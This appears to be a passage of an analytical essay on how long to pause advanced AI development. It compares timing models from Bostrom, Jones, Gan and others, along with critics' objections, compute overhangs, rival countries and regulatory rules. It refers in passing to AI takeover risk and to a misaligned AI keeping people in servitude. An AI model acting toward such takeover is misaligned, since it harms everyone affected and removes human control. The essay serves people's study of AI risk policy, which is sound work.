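Without discounting, doubling the quality of life after launch shortens the best delay in the example only from 9.6 to 9.5 years, because 1,400 years of ordinary life already outweigh anything that happens before launch. Quality matters much more with 3 percent discounting, where the best delay falls from 12.6 years to 6.7 if life becomes twice as good and to 3.4 if it becomes ten times as good.

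Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best delay would still be 2.8 years. People would then care only about their chance of reaching that life, and in the first few years of delay, research raises that chance by more than deaths and discounting reduce it.

Risk aversion pushes the other way. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, though the average outcome is the same as not playing. To capture this, he values x years of life (after discounting and adjusting for quality) at

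x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where a larger γ (gamma) means more aversion to risk. His middle value is 0.26. Someone with that value would need a 60 percent chance of doubling their life, instead of 50, before accepting the bet. In the example, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.8 years.

The 0.26 comes from health economics research on how people value extra years of life. Those people had ordinary lifespans, so applying the figure to a 1,400-year life is an extrapolation. A larger γ or a different curve would better fit people who think a few centuries would be enough, and would imply a longer wait.

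### Giving priority to the worse off

The best launch date varies widely from person to person, which the average doesn't show. On the same risk curve and without discounting, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch today. Someone who expects 20 more should want to wait 3.6 years, and someone who expects 60 more should want to wait 13.7. The best date is also earlier for people with a poor quality of life, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

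*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose half the population expects 20 more years and the other half 60. The best delay is 7.6 years if everyone counts equally and 6.0 years if the people with 20 years left count double. Bostrom therefore expects priority for the worse off to shorten the best pause. He finds that poor countries are no exception, because their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

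The result depends on who counts as worse off. If it is those with the least life ahead of them, the old get priority and the pause shortens, but if it is those who have had the least life so far, the young get priority and the pause lengthens. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, since both would otherwise have lives of the same length.

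The view that would lengthen the pause most is one Bostrom calls the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. Success would then be worth less, and the young would have the most to lose, because a failed launch would stop them from reaching 70. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they would risk a grandchild's ordinary lifespan for a chance to live for centuries themselves.

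Bostrom considers concern for relatives. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel.

### When the benefit is wealth

In Bostrom's model, the benefit of AI is mainly longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from economic growth and reaches much more cautious answers, at least for some values. In its simplest version, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, figures that Jones chose for illustration. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level forever.

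Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ extinction risk.

Society should turn the AI off when the value of a year of life reaches 10 times yearly consumption. For the average American the ratio is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption means less to them.

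How quickly that happens depends on γ, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit, and a chance of infinite wealth would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, the average American is at six-sevenths of that ceiling if γ is 2, so even infinite wealth would justify no more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the limit is one in 13.

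The decision is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5, below 6, and the average American should want the AI off at once for every γ in the table. Poorer people may still want it on. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, which is below 5.

Jones makes an exception for AI that reduces mortality. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does, and it can offset the risk of extinction directly, so even people with a high γ can tolerate large risks. This is why Bostrom's answers accept much more risk. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should use Jones's result without the exception, and with a γ of 2 would want a far safer system.

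Jones's model has no safety research, so its only cautious choice is to stop using the AI. A later extension allows a pause in which research lowers the yearly risk. In the 2 percent case, the AI becomes worth using once the yearly risk falls below 10/6, or 1.67 percent. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, that takes less than two years, so the recommendation changes from stopping to waiting.

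The extension also assumes that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, which weakens the case for taking risks. In one setting, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. The effect of a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the discounted value of the future to a gain of 3.3 percent. When research lowers the risk quickly, the best pause lasts 5 years in one setting and 13 in another. A lower discount rate makes the best pauses longer, because the benefits of growth come soon after launch and patient people mind the delay less. These lengths are rough, because the extension's author later reported a coding error that had made the program stop at local optima. A corrected version found pauses worthwhile where the original had not.

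### Counting future generations

All of Bostrom's results rest on a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people who already exist. On an *impersonal* view, the lives of people who might be born later count too, and extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also prevents those lives.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays to technology can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could flourish for another billion years. Delaying the start by one year loses a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, so that reduction is worth a delay of ten million years.

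On this view the lost time hardly matters, and the main reason not to wait forever is that something else might destroy humanity first. That gives the 45 years in the first table. Without other dangers, the best time to launch in the billion-year calculation would be after about 210 years, provided research kept removing 8 percent of the remaining risk from AI every year. By then the risk would be so small that another year of research would save less than a billionth of the future.

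The next table scores four plans by both standards. Success means that humanity survives until launch and the launch goes well.

| Launch after | Expected remaining life of people now alive | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 700 years | 50% |
| 9.6 years | 863 years | 77% |
| 20.7 years | 776 years | 89% |
| 45 years | 477 years | 94% |

Waiting 9.6 years is better than launching now by both standards, but the two conflict after that. The third plan comes from a reader of Bostrom's paper, who asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. In this example they would wait more than twice as long, and the risk at launch would fall from 22 percent to 9 percent. The last 24 years of the longest plan are a much worse trade, adding about 5 percentage points to the chance of success and taking away almost 300 years of expected life.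 Moderate concern for future people therefore justifies waiting about a decade beyond the 9.6 years, but a 45-year wait is justified only if that concern overrides everything else.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the choice of view especially strange coming from Bostrom, who argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by even a millionth of a percentage point was worth more than 100 million lives. Häggström calls the new paper a motte-and-bailey, in which someone suggests a bold conclusion but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold conclusion is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying is only what follows from one view. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first, particularly since the one from an impersonal view may never appear.

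Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He said it might be one part of a better theory, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes, and he thinks it is worth working out what each faction would want. He agreed that people would probably quote the paper out of context.

The parliament is a reasonable way to use the result, but it leads to a different length of delay. If humanity's survival counts for as much as another 1,400 years of life for every person now alive, and the background risk is still 0.1 percent, the best delay in the example is about 18 years, almost twice the person-affecting answer.

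Other critics said that the model is wrong even about the people it counts, because living people want their children to have good lives and the world not to end, and many have no wish to live for centuries. Häggström thinks that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. One forum critic added that earlier generations, following the model's reasoning, would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

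Bostrom replied that the paper covers concern for children, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. He concedes most of the objection with this reply, because people who object to extinction for reasons beyond their own deaths should want a longer pause than the paper recommends.

How much people care about future generations is less clear. Critics pointed to climate policy, which is planned decades ahead, and to rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people now alive and leave large debts to their successors, so their behavior is closer to benefiting current citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. Another participant cited a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The critics are right that giving future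 people less weight differs from giving them none, and in the example even a 10 percent sacrifice adds 11 years.

One objection to the 97 percent figure is that it treats a 97 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the number of deaths is the same, and that the killing would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

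The reader who had raised the objection replied that in the later models, too, the best launch date often comes while the risk is still high, even though waiting a few more decades would bring the risk close to zero. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats that date as permission to launch.

Other critics thought the model makes failure too mild because it treats death as the worst outcome. A misaligned AI, or one that obeys a few powerful people, might keep others alive in permanent servitude or suffering. The formula can include such outcomes. If a failed launch is as bad as a successful one is good, each percentage point of risk counts double, and the best delay in the example rises from 9.6 to 17.9 years. Each further doubling adds 8.3 years, the time research takes to halve the risk. People who fear such outcomes can therefore want a long pause without giving future generations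 any weight.

Häggström's remaining objection is about who decides. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he considers requiring everyone's consent too strict because it would amount to a ban. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom told another critic that people can study how different launch dates would affect different interests without settling who should choose the date, and that the actual decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process anyway. This defends the analysis but doesn't answer Häggström, because if consent is a condition for launching, a pause has to last until most people agree, even if the formula gives an earlier date.

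## How sensitive the recommended length is

Changing one input of a timing model can shift the best pause length by 10 or 20 years. How much this matters depends on what people would lose by keeping the old length, and that loss is often small even when the shift is large.

### What a wrong length loses

In the running example, launching today carries a 50 percent risk, safety work removes 8 percent of the remaining risk each year, and the aim is to maximize expected years of life for people now alive. The best pause under Bostrom's formula is 9.6 years. The next table gives the value of other pause lengths under the same formula.

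| Pause | Expected remaining life | Lost compared with the best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 years | 19% | 50% |
| 5 years | 833 years | 3% | 33% |
| 9.6 years | 863 years | 0% | 22% |
| 15 years | 837 years | 3% | 14% |
| 20 years | 785 years | 9% | 9% |
| 30 years | 655 years | 24% | 4% |

Any pause of about 4 to 17 years achieves within roughly 5 percent of the value of the best pause. Near the best length, the gain from another year of research almost equals the loss from another year of deaths, so an error of a few years in either direction makes little difference.

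Three percent is still almost 30 years of expected life per person, because a successful launch is worth so much in this model. Two pauses of nearly equal value can also carry very different risks. Launching after five years has a 33 percent chance of killing everyone, compared with 14 percent after 15 years. Someone who gives even a little extra weight to human survival should therefore choose from the longer end of the range. For someone who counts only survival, the best pause was 45 years, and launching after 9.6 years would give up 18 percent of the achievable chance of success.

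Planners will probably also get some inputs wrong. Each row of the next illustration changes one input of the running example and shows how much each of four plans would lose, as a share of what the best pause for that row would achieve.

| What is really true | Best pause | Launch now | 5 years | 9.6 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs are right | 9.6 years | 19% | 3% | 0% | 9% |
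| Research removes 50% of the risk a year | 3.9 years | 43% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Research removes 1% a year | none | 0% | 7% | 13% | 26% |
| Today's risk is 20% | none | 0% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Today's risk is 80% | 15.3 years | 63% | 22% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.8% of people die each year, not 2.5% | 22 years | 36% | 18% | 8% | under 1% |

The best pause ranges from zero to 22 years across the rows, but the 9.6-year plan never loses more than 13 percent of what was achievable. An eight-year plan does slightly better, losing at most 11 percent. Launching now is the best plan in two rows and a very bad one in the others. When safety research is fast or the danger is greater than expected, launching now loses around half or more of what was achievable.

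Most of these losses also apply only if the planner never notices the mistake. Suppose a planner sets out to wait 9.6 years. If they learn after four years that research is removing half the risk each year, and launch then, they lose almost nothing. If they learn after three years that research is removing only 1 percent of the risk each year, and launch then, they lose 4 percent instead of 13 percent.

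A medium-length pause works well here because the risk falls smoothly in every row. It works badly when beliefs have two peaks. For example, in the earlier case where alignment was either already solved or 20 years away, a ten-year pause did 23 percent worse than the best plan.

### If death rates change during the pause

The base formula assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year until launch. Bostrom also considers what happens if that rate changes when AGI becomes available. He uses the model that has a burst of safety progress and discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The table shows the best pause if AGI is available now and, after the burst, research removes 5 percent of the risk each year.

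| Death rate during the pause | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with a 1.5% discount rate | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |

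In this model, deaths and discounting together reduce the value of a launch by about 5.5 percent for each year of delay. If almost nobody dies during the pause, the figure is still 3.1 percent because of discounting. With the lower discount rate, it is 1.6 percent, and the best pauses at high starting risks last for decades.

Bostrom says that lower mortality lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically. That is fair for the cases where AGI is still years away. If it is 20 years off and research removes 10 percent of the risk a year until then, the best pause for a 50 percent starting risk is 3.6 months whether or not death rates fall. But his description doesn't fit the right side of the table, where lower mortality lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18 or more.

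He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than to fall around the time AGI arrives. Systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control swarms of drones, disrupt politics or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war, but new medicines have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He counts the likely rise in deaths as another reason to keep any pause short once dangerous systems exist.

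The prospect of better medicine could lengthen the recommended pause before any treatment saved a life, because people would expect to live longer. Suppose they became confident that aging would slow by 90 percent within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then involve about as many deaths as waiting 9.5 years does now, because the death rate would stay at its present level for five years and be a tenth of that for the other 45.

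One reader of Bostrom's online version objected that he models safety progress in great detail but treats this possibility as a side calculation, with no estimate of how likely it is. This is a good objection, and the base formula shows how much it matters. Let b be the chance each year that ordinary medicine achieves the same low death rate as a successful launch. Once that happens, nobody needs to gamble on a launch to live for 1,400 years. Waiting another year now has an additional benefit, since the cure might arrive and spare people a launch that would have failed. The risk at which people should launch becomes

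p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + b),

so the chance of a cure enters the threshold in the same way as faster safety research. In the running example, a 2 percent chance each year lengthens the best pause from 9.6 to 11.7 years, and a 5 percent chance lengthens it to 14.2. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, people with no hope of a cure should launch at once. With a 5 percent yearly chance of one, they should wait for it for up to 56 years.

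Another reader brought up cryonics, preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best timeline, but noted that hardly anyone chooses to be preserved and that longevity research has been slow so far. If everyone who died during the pause were preserved and had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best pause in the running example would double to about 20 years.

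### Danger from the systems already running

Bostrom's base formula also leaves out any danger from existing AI systems, which would act like a higher death rate before launch. If those systems had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and a successful launch ended that danger, the best pause in the running example would fall from 9.6 years to 6.5. At 2.5 percent a year, it would fall to 3.6.

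A slowdown in which nobody learns anything raises total risk, because it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. To measure the effect over a whole takeoff, Gan adds up danger over levels of capability instead of over months, following *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2026 working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

Gan's example is a pair of *compute floors*, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. They leave 7.7 percent for capability research instead of 50, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research is worthless, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 percent. A rule that lets capability researchers use only models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end of the takeoff, when each extra month is most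 dangerous.

The floors raise the risk only if safety research is almost worthless. At a hundredth of the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's estimates, they still raise it, to 79.6 percent. At a quarter of the fitted value they lower it by about 15 percentage points, and at the full value by 59.

A monthly cap on the hazard is riskier, because the delay grows as research gets weaker. With research at a quarter of the fitted productivity, the cap leads to a 52-month delay and raises the total risk by 20 points.

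That last result depends on what one holds fixed when assuming weaker research. Gan rescales the danger so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, and at half the fitted productivity the cap then raises the risk by 6.6 points. If the systems are instead as dangerous as before and only the research is worse, full speed at that productivity carries a 93.5 percent risk, and the cap lowers it to 88.1 percent. The rescaled version suits someone who starts by estimating the overall risk, and the other suits someone who starts by estimating how dangerous the technology is.

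### Stockpiled computing power

Companies keep acquiring chips during a pause, so development can go faster when it resumes. In Gan's scenario, a company pauses for the first 12 months of the takeoff and then returns to its usual division of computing power. It resumes at double its original speed, is still a third faster at the end, and finishes only about five months late.

If safety research achieves nothing, this catching up lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points. The pause itself adds little danger because the first model is fairly safe, and the company then spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. The effect reverses if the pause starts after month 12.8, because the company then spends the year with a more dangerous model.

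Gan's calculation assumes that taking a step twice as fast is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. Many people who worry about an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power that makes later progress abrupt, believe that faster steps are more dangerous. As an illustration using Gan's formulas, if the danger of each step grew in proportion to its speed, the same pause in the same scenario would raise the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points instead of lowering it by almost five. Nobody has evidence on how the danger of a step varies with its speed, so it is uncertain whether a pause that produces no safety knowledge would raise or lower the chance of catastrophe.

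The AI Futures Project has warned that chips left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. In the extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, and then nobody could govern them. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid much of this problem, but it would have to restrict a much larger industry.

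### Rivals and agreements

A government can choose how long to pause only if its rivals let it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that both stop capability research, continue safety research and pay to monitor each other. Each benefits from the lower risk and saves the cost of development, but each could also gain by advancing in secret. The prospect of the other country finding out in time to restart its own program deters cheating.

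Growing computing power weakens this deterrent even if both countries comply. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other country would have to respond. More monitoring can compensate for this, but eventually its cost exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

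| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

The figures depend on assumed national payoffs, and an all-out race is also a stable outcome of the game. Still, they imply a limit on pause length that does not depend on how hard alignment is. A 1.3-year pause, the most common recommendation in Bostrom's model with a burst of safety progress, would fit within the basic agreement. The 6.3-year pause he finds best at high risk would be too long for any of the agreements. The five-year pause in a plan by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree on terms in 2029, stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040,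 would also be too long. Since the limit comes from the growth of computing power, an agreement that froze both countries' stocks of chips should last longer.

A country that slows down alone may make its own companies safer but the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on hazard or a lag on research models lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global risk. Both rules slow development late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high capability. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly over the takeoff.

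The same difficulty arises between companies. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but that would only partly solve the problem. Making every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety would lower the risk in the model from 75 percent to 54 percent, while a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent.

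Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule on their own, because none could get ahead of the others. In practice, companies publish late and incompletely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals catch up.

Gan also describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time, and either could cause a disaster that hurts both. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, in which case hidden progress makes it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. If the model is right, the beliefs that call for a long pause also make one easier to sustain. A long pause would be warranted but hard to sustain if the true risk were high and the public estimate of it low.

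### Pauses that never end, or end too soon

The models assume that a pause ends on the chosen date. Bostrom worries that a pause presented as a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, either officially or through endless extensions. He says this could happen without weakness of will, because the people with influence over the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so personally better off waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, others in the same position would have taken over.

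In the running example, people would live another 40 years on average if a pause became permanent, compared with the 863 years they could expect from the best pause. A planned pause of 9.6 years is still better than launching today if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 20 percent. If instead each year of the pause has a 1 percent chance of making it permanent, the best length to plan for is 6.6 years. The risk of a permanent pause is a weaker reason to plan a shorter one for people who would find a permanent ban acceptable.

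A pause that collapses early does less damage in the same example. If a pause meant to last 9.6 years ended after two, people would lose only 11 percent of what the full pause would have achieved, because the early years remove the most risk. They would still be better off than if they had launched at once. The exception is again a problem that needs one long program of work, where a pause that ends before the work is finished gains nothing.

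The result is different when the pause ends because someone else launches. Suppose the leading developer pauses for two years, and a less careful rival then overtakes it and launches. If the leader had launched at that point, the risk would have been 42 percent. The pause was a mistake if the rival's risk is above about 48 percent, which is only slightly higher. Developers and governments that pause alone therefore need a good estimate of how long their lead will last, and should probably end the pause before the lead runs out.

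Bostrom lists other ways an attempt to pause could go wrong. Work might move underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into military programs, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Enforcing the pause might require a system of control that later serves a more authoritarian state. A campaign that warned of disaster and failed to get a pause might discredit its members if nothing bad happened soon afterward. He does not give any of these a probability, and he concludes that his results don't support a particular policy on their own.

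These dangers depend on the kind of pause. A company that slows down to use up its own lead avoids most of them. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of them, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that stigmatizes the technology. A strictly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for secret work to continue, but Bostrom considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent. He thinks a more limited pause is possible if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI. They could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers were idle.

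### Slower takeoffs, lower risk and different safety technology

Gan tests the results on safety productivity by changing the scenario. One test doubles the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months and keeps the 12-month limit on delay.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest productivity at which any plan could keep both the cap and the deadline | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lowest productivity at which learning first and then replaying development works | 0.69 | 0.59 |
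| Customers' loss over five years under that plan | 13% | 43% |
| Change in risk from compute floors if safety research is worthless | +5.4 points | +1.7 points |
| Change in risk from a 12-month pause at the start if safety research is worthless | −4.7 points | −2.3 points |

A slower takeoff makes the regulator's promises somewhat easier to keep, because the company has more time to learn. It also makes the plan much worse for customers, who get no computing power until month 48. Nearly all of Gan's comparisons keep their direction. The exception is the monthly cap at half the fitted productivity, which raised the risk by 6.6 points in the faster takeoff but leaves it almost unchanged in the slower one.

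The best date to start a pause can shift by many months even when the choice of date has little effect on the risk. If half of all early safety knowledge becomes obsolete during the takeoff, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from month 2 to month 21, but starting at once instead raises the risk by only about one point. The date matters more if safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start is then month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about six points compared with pausing immediately, which is twice the gain from waiting in the faster takeoff. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have a better case for pausing late.

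Another test lowers the risk at full speed from 75 percent, since Gan notes that other estimates are lower. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent leaves all the productivity thresholds unchanged.

This result is less general than it appears, because Gan lowers the monthly cap in proportion to the danger. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, keeping the original cap would reduce the minimum learning time from 17.2 months to about 10.5, and the lowest workable productivity from 0.57 to 0.35. The required delay is independent of the level of danger only if the regulator wants to cut that danger by the same factor each time. A regulator who wants to keep the hazard below a fixed level should require a shorter delay for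 a safer technology.

The last test compares six rules under ten versions of the safety technology. The versions vary how productive safety research is, whether it improves with stronger models or more computing power, how much of the knowledge it produces lasts, whether it speeds up capability research, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. Gan adjusts each rule to use 12 months of delay, except the minimum safety share, which takes computing power only from customers and causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75 percent risk.

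| Rule | Main scenario | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | 59 | 15 | 71 |
| Pause, with capability computing power moved to safety | 55 | 21 | 68 |
| Minimum safety share, no delay | 29 | 7 | 44 |
| Pause, with all computing power moved to customers | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| Monthly cap on hazard | 11 | raises risk by 24 | 74 |
| Research limited to older models | 7 | raises risk by 12 | 36 |

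In the main scenario, the same year of delay removes between 7 and 59 points of risk, depending on when the company slows down and how it uses its computing power. A safety share with no delay does better there than three of the rules that use the whole year. Compute floors and a pause devoted to safety work lower the risk in every version, while the cap and the limit on research models do well only when late safety work is especially valuable. Someone who is unsure which version is true should choose a compute floor or a safety pause, and has more to gain from using the delay well than from settling whether it should last 10 or 14 months.
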